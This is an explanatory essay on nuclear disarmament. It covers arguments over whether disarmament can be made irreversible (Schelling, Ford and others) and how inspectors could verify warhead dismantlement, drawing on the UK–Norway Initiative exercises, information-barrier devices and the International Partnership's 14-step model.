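The National Academy of Sciences committee had two objections to a permitted capacity to rebuild. The first was that it would make cheating easier and harder to detect. A secret programme could draw on the legal one's staff, equipment and experience, and inspectors would have to distinguish its work from similar legal work. In the example, B would take longer to notice, which would increase A's lead. The second objection was that countries might rush to rearm in a crisis and make it worse. The committee thought stricter limits on weapons work would simplify inspection and give other states longer to respond.

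Perkovich and Acton, whom Cliff and colleagues quote, doubted that the plants would survive an attack. For weaponless deterrence to work, they wrote, it must be "effectively impossible for one state to destroy another's nuclear weapons complex". Yet inspectors would need to know where the plants were and what they did, so an attacker would probably know too. Conventional weapons might be enough to destroy them. The United States and Israel used such weapons to attack Iran's safeguarded nuclear sites.

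The National Academy of Sciences committee suggested using several sites, deep burial or rapid dispersal as protection. These measures might work, but a country with several deeply buried weapons plants would look less disarmed to its neighbours, and inspectors would have more to watch.

Perkovich and Acton also questioned whether states could keep the skilled staff needed to rebuild. Nuclear-armed states already worry about recruiting and retaining these people, and would probably find it harder with no weapons to look after. Ritchie drew the same conclusion from the decline in American readiness to test. If every country lost these skills at the same rate, rebuilding would take longer everywhere and no country would gain a lead, so a disarmed world would not necessarily be less stable. But the rates would almost certainly differ, and governments would have to guess at each other's.

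### Schelling's nervous world

Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped develop the theory of nuclear deterrence, thought that eliminating nuclear arsenals would start a competition among countries to be ready to rebuild them. In *A world without nuclear weapons?*, Schelling (2009) complained that supporters of abolition had not explained why it would be safer than a world with some nuclear weapons. He had argued in 1976 that "having the bomb" is a matter of degree. He compared it to Switzerland's army, which barely existed but could be raised within a day of a decision to do so. He thought it was useful to describe a nuclear power by a schedule of how many weapons it could produce by what date. Every nuclear power would still have such a schedule after disarmament.

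Schelling worried most about a major war. No country had nuclear weapons when the Second World War began in 1939, and the United States invented, built and used them before it ended. In a future war, or even when one seemed likely, each government would expect the others to start rebuilding their weapons and would feel obliged to do the same. Schelling also assumed that responsible governments would have hidden fissile material for this purpose, since enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in his refrigerator's freezer.

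He suggested that the winner of this race might use its first weapons on the enemy's weapons plants while it built more and demanded surrender. It might instead threaten a nuclear attack unless the enemy let the winner's inspectors, or saboteurs, search for and dismantle those plants, or it might strike at the enemy's leadership. The winning government would see any of these actions as self-defense. He thought it just possible that the rivals would instead agree to build small arsenals together, under the inspection arrangements they had set up for disarmament.

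Schelling concluded that a dozen or so countries would keep "hair-trigger mobilization plans" and choose targets in each other's territory, so that "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis". His earlier book *Arms and Influence*, excerpted by the blog Isegoria (2026), makes a similar point about 1914, when railway timetables and army reserves made mobilisation hard and dangerous to stop. This situation corresponds to the middle row of the second table, in which fear of being second is enough to start a race.

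This is also Schelling's answer to the analyst Barry Blechman, whom Cliff and colleagues cite as saying that if everyone rearmed, the world would be no worse off than it is now. Schelling pointed out that the United States took a couple of decades to learn how to protect its nuclear forces from surprise attack. Countries rebuilding in a hurry would have a few exposed weapons and no such experience with their new forces, so the world could be in much greater danger than before, even with the same kinds of weapons.

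Alex Bollfrass, then working on disarmament at the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, thought Schelling overestimated what a few bombs could do. In *Freezer Burn, Part II* (2009), he cited the historian Ward Wilson's argument that destroying cities does not win wars. The Union burned Atlanta and took Richmond, but the Civil War ended only when the Confederate armies faced certain defeat. Bollfrass accepted that every government would have a plan to rearm, but he expected governments to weigh the consequences before carrying it out, particularly if they had agreed on a strong conventional response to any violation. He also thought only the United States and Russia could hide enough material to stay close to a weapon.

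Wilson's history does not rebut Schelling's first scenario, in which the first weapons hit the handful of plants that the other side needs to rebuild. Ten bombs might well be enough for that. Bollfrass argues more convincingly that the major powers would not have disarmed unless relations between them had improved a great deal. The National Academy of Sciences committee similarly noted that hidden bombs might not matter much between countries as friendly as the United States, Britain and France. But relations can worsen again after disarmament, so the arrangement would have to survive hostility that its founders had not expected.

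Michael O'Hanlon (Brookings, 2012) proposed that an abolition treaty include clear rules for when major powers could consider rearming after another state had broken it. Such rules might slow a race to rearm if they required an agreed finding that the treaty had been violated, though a government that feared losing its weapons plants might not wait for that finding.

### Ford's critique

Ford presented his critique in December 2024 at a workshop on irreversibility at Wilton Park. His first complaint, about honesty, is that irreversible disarmament in the strong sense is "simply a fiction", because a country that has built nuclear weapons from scratch can do it again, and more easily the second time. He thinks demanding the impossible makes no moral sense. He accepts that it can be useful to study how slow or expensive rearmament would be, but he thinks the word "irreversible" leaves no room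 for such matters of degree.

This is a fair criticism of the dictionary meaning and of a literal reading of step 5. It is weaker against the VERTIC scale, which already provides the "it depends" answers that Ford wants.

Ford's second objection is that irreversibility may be undesirable even where it is achievable. Governments acquire nuclear weapons because they see a need for them, and he thinks that need can be legitimate. He cites the International Court of Justice, which in 1996 left open whether a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons when its survival was at stake. He thinks it would be "a sort of madness" for a disarmed country to give up the option to rearm if it might face an existential threat that it could not counter in any other way.

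Ford and Schell both value the ability to rebuild, but for different purposes. In Schell's scheme, a disarmed state rebuilds only if another state does so first. Ford thinks a state might also rebuild because it was losing a conventional war, which would make it the first to rearm. If governments shared Ford's reasoning, weaponless deterrence would be weakest in wartime, when Schelling expected it to fail. Ford cites Schell and the 1946 report to show that even some supporters of disarmament saw value in reversibility, but he thinks their scheme would probably not work.

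Ford also argues that reversibility has already proved useful. He says the reserve of stored warheads allowed the United States to cut its deployed arsenal faster, and that the ability to produce new warheads has deterrent value. The United States shrank its weapons complex after the Cold War until it could do little more than maintain the arsenal it had. He fears that this encouraged Russia and China to build up their forces, because they knew the Americans would struggle to keep pace.

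The reserve is the better example, since William Perry, then defence secretary, described the policy in 1994 as a balance between leadership in reductions and hedging against an uncertain future. Ford gives no evidence from Russian or Chinese decision-making for his other claim and presents it as a fear. Both examples come from a country that kept a large arsenal throughout, so they support keeping some reserve during reductions much more than they support keeping weapons plants in a disarmed world.

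Finally, Ford argues that politics has to change first. Argentina and Brazil replaced their military governments before they settled their nuclear rivalry. South Africa dismantled its bombs as apartheid was ending and the communist threat that had worried its government was disappearing. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up Soviet weapons that, in Ford's view, they could not have maintained or used, and they received assurances about their security and territory. Ford adds that Ukraine might understandably feel some ambivalence today. He would rather the specialists worked on easing the rivalries that make countries want nuclear weapons, although he does not expect them to.

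Ford suggests working out when, and to what degree, irreversibility is desirable. Norway and the United Kingdom had said something similar in 2021, when they distinguished steps that should be irreversible from steps that need not be. The two governments could accept most of Ford's practical argument and still disagree with him about the goal.

### The charge of distraction

John Gower, Christine Parthemore and Kellerman argue that the search for irreversibility may delay disarmament or distract from it. They want disarmament to move faster, so they would stop making progress depend on irreversibility. Ford also sees the principle as an obstacle, but because he thinks that insisting on it may discourage nuclear-armed states from considering disarmament seriously. He would have states keep more ability to rebuild.

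Governments could cause delay if they wait for an agreed definition of irreversibility, although the 39 states that backed the principle in 2026 said this is not necessary. So far there is little sign that irreversibility has delayed anything, since other disputes caused the last two review conferences to fail.

The complaint that work on irreversibility distracts from reductions is harder to judge. Britain has funded research on irreversibility while raising its warhead ceiling, which fits the complaint but does not show that the research replaced reductions. Putting the subject off also has a drawback, because a country that leaves its fissile material and plants until last will be able to rebuild quickly for some time, whether or not anyone intended that.

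### Facts and acceptable risk

Some of these disagreements are about facts that governments could investigate, such as how long rebuilding would take, whether inspectors could distinguish permitted work from preparations to rearm, and whether buried plants would survive an attack. If inspectors could reliably spot preparations within days and the plants could survive, Schelling's race would be much less likely. Otherwise, Schell's plan would be hard to defend.

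Nobody can properly test some other factual questions without a disarmed world to observe. These include whether a handful of bombs would decide a war between major powers and whether nuclear weapons have prevented such wars since 1945. The National Academy of Sciences committee thought the weapons had probably made governments more cautious, but it saw no demonstrable link between possessing them and avoiding war. It listed other possible causes of the long peace, including the spread of democracy and trade.

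Even people who agreed on all the facts could disagree about which risk to accept. Suppose, again with invented figures, that they all believed today's arsenals carry a 0.1% chance each year of a nuclear war that kills 500 million people, and that a disarmed world would carry a 0.5% chance of one that kills five million. The average toll would be 500,000 deaths a year with the arsenals and 25,000 without them, which favours disarmament. But nuclear war would be five times as likely in the disarmed world, so someone who most wanted to prevent any use of nuclear weapons might choose to keep the arsenals. A government that expected to be the victim in the smaller war might also prefer to keep them.

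Schelling did not want to trade the "nuclear quiet" he saw in 2009 for an untested arrangement. The National Academy of Sciences committee was willing to work towards prohibition only if conditions made it safer on balance, and it warned that a badly designed ban could be more dangerous than small arsenals. Ford draws the line at a threat to a country's survival that the country cannot meet any other way. Most non-nuclear-weapon states have accepted the risk of facing such a threat for decades, some with a nuclear-armed ally's protection and many without.

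## Confirming that a warhead was dismantled: the UK–Norway Initiative

Whichever view of irreversibility a government takes, it will want to know that a rival has dismantled its warheads. Inspectors could confirm this by watching the work and examining the parts, but no nuclear-armed state is likely to let them. An enemy that knew a warhead's design could tailor its defences to it, and a state without nuclear weapons could learn how to build one. Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids nuclear-weapon states to help others acquire the weapons, and Article II forbids non-nuclear-weapon states to seek or receive such help. A British official who showed a Norwegian inspector the inside of a warhead could therefore put both countries in breach.

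But inspectors who see only closed containers may be watching technicians dismantle a fake. Macdonald and Kemp (2018), in *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols*, warn that a state could dismantle such "hoax objects" and keep its real warheads in a secret reserve. They require any method of authenticating a warhead (checking that it is genuine) to accept real warheads, reject hoaxes and reveal no secrets. Any two of these requirements are easy to meet. For example, opening the warhead meets the first two, and approving every object without looking meets the first and third.

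*The Disarmament Laboratory* (Plant, 2019) describes Field Test 34, in which American researchers in the 1960s examined whether inspectors could tell that fissile material had come from a dismantled weapon. They concluded that the owner would almost certainly have to disclose something about the weapon's design. States have since developed several ways to disclose less, but no state has yet tried to confirm the dismantlement of nuclear warheads under an arms control agreement.

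### Three yes-or-no questions

The Trilateral Initiative of 1996 to 2002 produced the first detailed scheme. The United States and Russia expected to submit surplus plutonium to the IAEA while it was still in classified forms, including intact components from dismantled warheads. Shea (2001), who ran the initiative's office at the IAEA, explains in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* that converting the plutonium to unclassified forms first could have delayed verification by decades. Shea also reports that the parties considered every available measurement method and found that each could reveal weapon secrets if inspectors saw the raw data.

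They therefore agreed that inspectors would see only the answers to three questions:

1. Does the container hold plutonium?
2. Is it weapons-grade, with less than one part plutonium-240 to ten parts plutonium-239?
3. Does its mass exceed an agreed threshold?

Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001), in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, describe a machine they designed to measure classified plutonium without revealing secret data. A gamma-ray detector would identify the plutonium and its isotopes, and a neutron counter would help determine the mass. Both would sit inside a shielded enclosure. The computers would have no hard drives and would store secret data only in memory that went blank without power. If anyone opened the system during a secret measurement, a separate circuit would cut the power, erasing the data. To check that the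 machine worked, inspectors could also run it in an open mode on unclassified plutonium and see the full results.

This secrecy made the machine hard to repair. Two American prototypes had intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode, when no diagnostic information was available, so engineers took a long time to track them down. It was harder still for the IAEA to make sure that nobody had rigged a machine, because each one had to be made in the country where inspectors would use it and approved by that country's security officials. Shea called this the agency's most challenging task. *Verification Is Possible* (Mayhew 2021) reports that the parties agreed to design, build and test the equipment together, but the initiative ended before they could do so. American and Russian laboratories were still testing a prototype in 2010, and the IAEA would have had to authenticate it separately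 before using it.

The three answers would not have shown that the plutonium came from a warhead, because a plain lump of weapons-grade plutonium would have passed if it was heavy enough. This mattered less for the Trilateral Initiative because its purpose was to keep surplus material out of weapons, whichever part of the programme it came from. Under the initiative's draft agreement, a state could not take back material it had submitted, which would have closed the loophole in voluntary safeguards that the New Agenda Coalition later complained about.

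### Torland and Luvania

The UK–Norway Initiative dealt with an earlier step, the dismantlement of the warhead itself. Britain offered in 2005 to work with other countries on verification, and British and Norwegian experts began joint research in 2007, with VERTIC as an independent observer. A nuclear-weapon state and a non-nuclear-weapon state had never collaborated on this kind of research before. The experts wanted to find out how a country like Norway could help verify dismantlement without learning anything that would help it build a weapon.

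*The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (Norway and United Kingdom, 2010) describes the two countries' first exercises, a preparatory visit in December 2008 and a full inspection in June 2009, both held in Norway. Norway played Torland, a nuclear-weapon state with ten remaining "Odin" bombs, and Britain played Luvania, a non-nuclear-weapon state that Torland had invited to watch it dismantle one of them. Because the countries had swapped roles, the hosts had no real weapon secrets to give away. The mock bomb contained radioactive cobalt-60 in place of plutonium.

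The inspectors tried to maintain a chain of custody, an unbroken record showing that nobody had swapped, opened or removed the object they were following:

1. A few inspectors looked at the bomb's outer casing and compared its dimensions and serial numbers with partly censored documents.
2. The team swept the dismantlement area for gamma rays and neutrons, to rule out hidden material, and then had it sealed.
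3. They measured the closed container that was supposed to hold the bomb, using an information barrier, a device that showed them only a red or green light.
4. Torland's technicians took the bomb apart over several days. At agreed points they presented the pit in a different closed container, and the inspectors measured it again.
5. The inspectors checked every other container with ordinary radiation detectors before it left, and swept the area again at the end.
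6. The pit spent each night in a sealed room. When it reached a monitored store, the two countries considered the dismantlement complete.

Torland supplied the seals, so Luvania needed a way to tell whether someone had replaced one. The inspectors covered each seal with glue containing glitter, which set in a random pattern that would be very hard to copy. They photographed the pattern and later switched back and forth between the old and new photographs on a screen, so that any difference would stand out.

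Torland controlled the visit through managed access, a set of rules that let inspectors into a sensitive site while hiding what they may not see. The hosts checked the inspectors' identities, took their phones and watches, searched them with a metal detector and escorted them everywhere. They shrouded sensitive equipment and marked areas the inspectors could not enter. The inspectors wrote on numbered notepads, which the hosts collected and read before releasing. Inside the secure area, Torland's staff provided and operated all the equipment while the inspectors watched. The inspectors could use their own computers only in an office outside that area. Some steps, such as the background checks and the change into clothes provided by Torland, took place only on paper.

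### What the inspectors could conclude

The Luvanian team reported high confidence that the declared objects had gone through the declared process. The information barrier had shown a green light all four times, and the inspectors considered Torland's cooperation exemplary. Torland was satisfied that it had revealed no secrets.

But none of the measurements could show that the object was an Odin bomb. Norway and the United Kingdom call this the initialisation problem. If Torland had put a hoax in the first container, Luvania would have followed it from room to room and certified that Torland had dismantled a bomb. Torland's documents were some help, but the British and Norwegian governments thought such documents would have limited value unless measurements supported them.

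The exercise also exposed weaknesses in the chain of custody. Some seals peeled off the painted walls, and the inspectors found the vehicles almost impossible to seal properly. They could not seal the shrouds over the tools either, because Torland's technicians needed the tools, and a shroud could have hidden a shielded container for smuggling material out. At times the inspectors outnumbered their hosts, and some could have taken measurements without Torland's supervision. The participants identified several points at which Torland might have diverted material, but thought a real host might hesitate to use these opportunities because it could not have predicted them and they were unlikely to recur.

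Security had been fairly relaxed in 2009, so the next exercise concentrated on it. The British hosted this exercise in December 2010 at the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's warheads, in an area unconnected with dismantling them. Norwegians played the inspectors, who visited a building where warheads would arrive and be stored to prepare for a later inspection. This time Torland's team had instructions to put security first and only respond to requests.

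According to Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), the hosts would not provide plans of the building, and their vague language led to misunderstandings about its purpose. They also refused to explain how the warhead container was built, so the inspectors couldn't judge whether their seals would work on it or whether someone could fool a detector placed beside it. Fire and explosives regulations limited how many inspectors could go in at once. The inspectors completed their tasks but had a "low level of confidence" in the results, according to the UK-Norway Initiative's slide presentation *The United Kingdom* (2012). Plant adds that the visit convinced Norwegian participants that the security problems their British colleagues had described were real.

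### A device that both sides can trust

The two countries built their information barrier from a joint design, using standard electronic parts and a battery so that it could work in the field. A measurement has five steps:

1. Host staff place the closed container beside a germanium detector while the inspectors watch.
2. The detector records the energies of the gamma rays coming from the container, which differ from one isotope to another.
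3. The electronic unit compares them with a test that both countries have agreed.
4. It shows a green light if the object passes and a red light if it fails.
5. It immediately deletes the measurement data.

In 2009 the device tested for cobalt-60. The engineers later adapted it for plutonium, to check whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 was above a threshold. In 2012 they tested it on samples of several hundred grams at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland. They then improved the analysis and tested the device again in 2014 on standard samples. It did not measure mass, so its test was less demanding than that of the Trilateral Initiative's machine. Its designers described it as a research tool and published the full design.

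Both sides have to trust the same device because neither can check its answer independently. The host fears that it might secretly record or transmit the measurements, and the inspectors fear that it might show green whatever is in the container. If each side brought its own device, the host would have to expose secret data to a foreign-built machine, and the inspectors would have no reason to believe the host's machine. Designing the device jointly lets both sides know what each part should do, but they must still check that the device in the room matches the design and that nobody has altered it.

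The British and Norwegian engineers made their device modular so that inspectors could check its parts. Before a measurement, inspectors could ask the host to swap any module for a spare, then take the removed one away for examination. After the measurement, they could examine every part except the data-processing module, which had handled the secret measurements. The engineers also wrote the software in two programming languages to see which version was easier to check. In the 2009 exercise, however, neither side authenticated the equipment.

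Even an honest barrier gives something away. Macdonald and Kemp measure this by how much more likely the inspector thinks the true value is after a measurement:

information gained (in bits) = log₂ (probability after ÷ probability before)

Suppose an inspector thinks eight different plutonium masses are equally likely. A green light that rules out four of them raises the probability of the true mass from 1/8 to 1/4, a gain of one bit of information. Two more answers, at well-chosen thresholds, would reveal the mass exactly. The two sides therefore have to agree on the thresholds and the number of measurements in advance. Macdonald and Kemp show that the owner can calculate a minimum for the inspector's average gain by knowing only the warhead and the measurement. The rest of the gain depends on how wrong the inspector's earlier beliefs were, which the owner can only guess.

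### Comparing warheads

Another approach is to compare the object with a template, a warhead that the inspectors already accept as genuine. They need to know only whether the two match, not what is inside either one. A fake would have to match a real warhead in everything the inspectors measured, which is much harder than containing enough plutonium of the right kind.

Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, tested a way to do this without any software. A generator sends short pulses of neutrons through the object towards a detector two metres away. Each isotope strongly absorbs neutrons of particular energies, and slower neutrons arrive later, so the pattern of arrival times reveals a great deal about what the object contains.

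Two layers of protection keep most of this information from the inspectors. The first is an electronic circuit that counts neutrons only in agreed time windows and discards all other data before it can be recorded. In the test, one window ran from 54 to 58 microseconds after the pulse, when neutrons that uranium-235 absorbs would have arrived. The other ran from 95 to 105 microseconds, when neither of the two main uranium isotopes has a strong effect. The ratio of the first count rate to the second falls as the amount of uranium-235 increases.

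The second layer is a uranium foil whose thickness the host keeps secret. It stays in the beam while the inspectors measure the template and then the candidate. They can see whether the two readings match but can't tell how much of either comes from the foil, so they can't infer the warhead's contents.

Kowitt and colleagues use a circuit instead of a computer. It has about 500 components, each large enough for either side to X-ray or take apart, and only 15 of them ever carry the full signal from the detector. A modern chip has millions of components too small to inspect this way, so other researchers have suggested using computers from the 1980s.

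The experiment used a thin foil of highly enriched uranium as the template and a plate of depleted uranium, which contains very little uranium-235, as the hoax. The template gave ratios of 0.372 and 0.374 on two days, and the hoax gave 0.482. The gap was about six times the measurement uncertainty, so it is extremely unlikely to be due to chance.

This test was easy in some respects, because the objects were flat and the uranium in the hoax differed from that in the template about as much as possible. Kowitt and colleagues have not yet tried the circuit on plutonium or on a hoax made of the right material in the wrong shape. The neutron generator's output varied by more than 15% within a single day, and they excluded the unstable measurements from their result. Someone would also have to authenticate the detector, its power supply and the cables.

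For the equipment, they suggest that the inspecting state supply *n* identical copies. The host would take apart all but two, and both sides would use the remaining pair interchangeably. They put the chance of tampering going undetected at 2/[*n*(*n* − 1)], or about 2% for ten copies, which is the chance that two rigged copies would both be left intact. A single rigged copy among ten would be left intact one time in five, which a host might find too high if one copy were enough to leak the host's secrets.

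A template does not remove the initialisation problem, because the inspectors still need a first warhead that they believe is genuine. One option is to take it from a deployed missile they choose at random, since a state is unlikely to rely on missiles carrying fakes. Inspectors would then have to keep the template under seal for as long as they used it, and would need a separate template for each type of warhead.

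Records could also help. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov 2025) proposes a digital "passport" for each warhead. Whenever a warhead moved or changed status, its owner would send the other side a coded entry that revealed nothing at the time and that the owner could not alter later. The other side could ask to see selected entries. A ten-year history of this kind would be more convincing than a folder of censored papers. But the method depends on software, and it protects only against later changes to the record, so it would not prevent a false first entry.

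### From two countries to four

In 2015 Britain, Norway, Sweden and the United States began working together as the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership. Their main exercise, LETTERPRESS, took place over two weeks in October 2017 at RAF Honington, a former nuclear weapons base in England. Plant reports that the players used casings and containers from the WE177, a retired British bomb. The scenario covered the withdrawal of warheads from deployment, a much earlier stage than dismantlement. According to the four countries' statement on Sweden Abroad, the Swedish embassies' website, they tested the chain of custody during storage and transport, managed access, and ways to check that a site's declaration was complete. Starting at deployment could help with the initialisation problem, because inspectors who follow a warhead from its missile have better evidence that it is real. By 2019 the four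 countries had not published a detailed report on the exercise.

Britain and the United States had meanwhile done more realistic work together. In 2011 they monitored the dismantlement of a detailed mock-up warhead with real fissile material and simulated explosives at Burghfield, where Britain assembles its warheads. They could do this because a 1958 agreement lets them share nuclear secrets.

| Exercise | Inspectors from a non-nuclear-weapon state? | Object | Real nuclear weapons site? |
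|---|---|---|---|
| UK–Norway, 2009 | Played by Britain | Mock bomb with cobalt-60 | No |
| UK–Norway, 2010 | Yes, Norway | Container for the fictional bomb | Yes, but not the dismantlement area |
| UK–US, 2011 | No | Mock-up with real fissile material | Yes |
| LETTERPRESS, 2017 | Norway and Sweden took part | Casings and containers of a retired bomb | A former one |

A treaty would bring together inspectors from a non-nuclear-weapon state, real fissile material and a working dismantlement plant. No exercise in the table included all three.

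### What mock exercises can prove

The exercises are good evidence that foreign inspectors can work inside a high-security site under strict rules. They also revealed practical faults, such as peeling seals and too few escorts, that planners could easily have missed on paper. They are weaker evidence that inspectors would detect cheating. Torland's main goal in 2009 was to show that it was complying, so the exercise did not test whether Luvania's high confidence was justified. Torland's belief that it had protected its secrets is also hard to assess, because those secrets were not real.

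The inspectors' confidence also seems to have depended on how the hosts behaved. It was high in 2009, when the hosts were helpful, and low in 2010, when they were guarded. The exercises differed in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. But a state that was cheating could also be helpful. In their 2015 paper, Norway and the United Kingdom warned that inspectors could mistake trust in the other side's good intentions for confidence in their own ability to detect a violation. The two countries worked with King's College London to study how people form these judgements, using exercises in which students played the two sides. Officials from other countries at a 2011 workshop found the scenario realistic but thought real inspections might be more hostile, according to *The UK*, the UK-Norway Initiative's report on the workshop.

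Plant concludes that in its first years the initiative did more for mutual understanding than for technology. He also points out that Britain has never let anyone verify its reductions. The methods therefore remain untried on the British arsenal, the only one the initiative's sponsors could have opened to them, though the research is no less useful to other countries.

### The pit in the store

The 2009 exercise ended with an intact pit in a monitored store. A confirmed dismantlement is still reversible if the pit and the assembly plant survive. Luvania would know from seals and cameras if Torland took the pit back, but they would not stop Torland from rebuilding the bomb. Even if Torland had dismantled all ten bombs under inspection, it would not have risen above the lowest of VERTIC's five levels. Luvania would also have had no assurance that Torland had started with only ten. The International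 Partnership addresses that question with a 14-step model of a weapon's life.

The chain of custody still helps make disarmament harder to reverse. If inspectors lose track of a pit before the state destroys it, they may not know whether the plutonium they later see destroyed came from the warhead. They therefore need to follow the pit from the store to the plant that melts it down or changes its form. Once the material no longer has secret properties, they can measure it without an information barrier, much as the IAEA measures civil plutonium.

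## Verifying that a whole programme has ended: the International Partnership

The UK–Norway exercises followed a single bomb. The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification has studied how inspectors could follow every warhead in an arsenal, from the missile to the disposal of its parts, and how they could tell whether a state had declared all its warheads. The US State Department and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, launched the partnership in December 2014. Switzerland and the United States' *International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (2024) lists 30 member countries and the European Union. France, the United Kingdom and the United States are the only members with nuclear weapons.

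China and Russia observed the first phase of the work but did not take part in the second, according to Hiroshima Prefecture's yearly disarmament survey (2026). India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan are not members. The Partnership has therefore developed most of its methods without China and Russia, which have two of the three largest arsenals and may be reluctant to accept rules they did not help to write.

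In the first phase, which ended in 2017, the members drew up a model of a warhead's path to disposal. In the second phase (2018–2019), they carried out practical exercises. In the third (2020–2025), they invented a country called Ipindovia, which had 500 warheads. One working group studied how to verify that Ipindovia was reducing its warheads to zero, and another how to verify that it was keeping to a limit of 500. The members planned to begin a fourth phase in early 2026.

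The United Nations is starting similar work. In December 2025 the General Assembly voted by 170 to two to create a group of 21 technical experts on disarmament verification, who will meet between January 2027 and September 2029. Russia and the United States cast the two votes against, although the United States had co-founded the Partnership. A separate expert panel is due to present six policy memos in Geneva on 10 December 2026, according to *Exploring verification pathways* (2026), an announcement from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

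### Fourteen steps from missile to disposal

*Walkthrough Exercise Summary* (Dunn, 2017) sets out the 14 steps of the Partnership's model in a diagram. The last column of this table adds what a state would have to do to get a usable warhead back.

| Steps | What happens | What reversal would take |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Crews take the warhead off its missile or aircraft and store it at the base | Putting it back, within hours or days |
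| 3–5 | The warhead goes to a long-term store and then to the dismantlement plant | Driving it back to the base |
| 6–7 | The plant stores the warhead and moves it to the dismantlement area | The same |
| 8 | Technicians separate the fissile material from the high explosives | Reassembling the warhead |
| 9–10 | The plant moves the parts into temporary storage | Reassembling it, with parts, tools and staff still on one site |
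| 11–13 | The parts go to a monitored store and later to disposition plants | Collecting the parts, then reassembling |
| 14 | The state disposes of the parts or changes their form | Making new parts, and perhaps new fissile material |

Reversal is easiest at the first two steps, because the warhead and its missile are still at the same base. But the warhead stays whole until step 8. A state that moved its entire arsenal to step 7 and stopped would not have reached even the lowest of VERTIC's five levels.

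The Partnership concentrated at first on step 8, which its members considered the most essential and most difficult part to verify. Step 14 has a greater effect on how long rearmament would take. Norwegian experts pressed for more attention to it, and the second phase included work on irreversibility at the disposition stage.

The risk of a step being reversed secretly, rather than openly, is probably highest during transport (steps 3, 5, 11 and 13), when containers leave buildings that inspectors can monitor with fixed cameras and radiation detectors. At a meeting in Oslo in June 2025, the Partnership's members identified transport as a possible subject for future exercises.

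The model follows only weapons that already exist. None of the 14 steps covers the factories or the people who could make more.

### A day at an imaginary dismantlement plant

On 27 June 2017, members of the Partnership talked through steps 6 to 10. In their scenario, an international team was checking the first of many dismantlements under a future treaty. The inspectors would see only closed containers, and each dismantlement would take 14 working days.

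They would follow the weapon and its parts with tags, seals and measurements, much as the Luvanian team did in 2009, and would check for explosives as well as fissile material.

The participants thought existing tags and seals would do most of this job, but they found several complications:

- Some electronic seals might put energy into the weapon, so safety rules could exclude them until the explosives were out.
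- Plutonium is easier to detect with confidence than uranium, though uranium becomes easier to measure once it is outside the weapon.
- Explosives are harder to confirm than either. One suggestion was to let inspectors watch the host burn them. Another was to reconsider whether inspectors need to confirm them at all.
- Containers of electronics and tools would also leave the dismantlement area, as would the empty weapon container, and any of them could hide fissile material.

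To address the last problem, several participants proposed removing the declared fissile material and explosives first. Inspectors would then sweep the area with detectors before the other containers left, so that anything the host had held back would still be there. The participants also considered checking every container on its way out.

They concluded that international verification of dismantlement should be possible, although some uncertainty was unavoidable. No single check would be conclusive, but many checks over time could provide enough confidence. None of them would say how much confidence inspectors could reach, or how much governments would need.

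Additional checks provide less assurance if they can all fail for the same reason. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of three checks has an 80% chance of catching a swapped container. If their failures are unrelated, a swap gets past all three 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If all three rely on the same seal, and the host has a 20% chance of copying it, a swap gets past them 20% of the time. The initialisation problem is a shared failure of this kind, because every later seal check relies on the first container having held a real warhead.

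The scenario also assumed that the host cooperated fully and that both sides already trusted the equipment. These assumptions let the participants cover five steps in a day, but the exercise, like the one in 2009, did not test the procedure against a state trying to cheat.

### The practical exercises

The second phase included five practical exercises and technology demonstrations, according to NTI's *IPNDV Phase II Summary Report*. France and Germany led the best known, the Nuclear Disarmament Verification exercise (NuDiVe), at the Jülich research centre in Germany. The European Leadership Network's *10 at 10* (2024), a commentary on the Partnership's first decade, gives the dates of this exercise and its successors.

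| Date | Exercise | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | Table-top exercise, London | Checking declarations of warheads at deployment sites |
| 2019 and 2022 | NuDiVe, Jülich | Confirming that nobody diverts material around a simulated dismantlement |
| 2019 and 2023 | BeCamp and BeCamp2, Belgian Nuclear Research Centre | Measuring whether nuclear material is present or absent |

NuDiVe addressed the question the 2017 participants had raised about other containers. Its inspectors had to verify that no material was leaving the dismantlement area unnoticed. Inspectors can do this without learning much about the warhead, so the task is promising for an international team, although it does not solve the initialisation problem.

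The 2019 measurements in Belgium addressed part of that problem by using nuclear material for the first time in one of the Partnership's demonstrations. Real material is a better test of a detector than a substitute, but a laboratory sample lacks the explosives, casing and shielding that complicate measurements on a warhead. Dunn had reported in 2017 that the technologies still needed testing outside the laboratory, and that it was too soon to judge how they would work on actual weapons in actual plants.

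In 2024 Switzerland and the United States credited the Partnership with a "substantial toolkit" of methods but accepted that more development was needed. The European Leadership Network lists some of the unfinished work, including how to verify disposition, how to manage without radiation measurements and information barriers, and how to verify that a place contains no weapons, which is essential for addressing the question of hidden warheads.

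### Warheads that nobody declared

Inspectors call a declaration correct if everything it lists is as the state describes it, and complete if nothing is missing from it. The 14 steps deal almost entirely with correctness.

Correctness is much easier to check because inspectors can take a sample. Suppose Ipindovia declares 500 warheads, of which 50 are fakes, and inspectors can reliably recognise a fake. If they examine 20 at random, they have about an 88% chance of finding at least one. Now suppose all 500 are real and Ipindovia has another 50 in a disused mine. The inspectors could examine every declared warhead and follow each one to step 14 without learning anything about the mine.

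Hidden warheads also matter more as the declared number falls. Ten extra warheads would add 2% to an arsenal of 500 and might make little military difference. If every country had declared zero, those ten could be the only nuclear weapons in the world. A method good enough to enforce a limit of 500 may therefore be inadequate for abolition.

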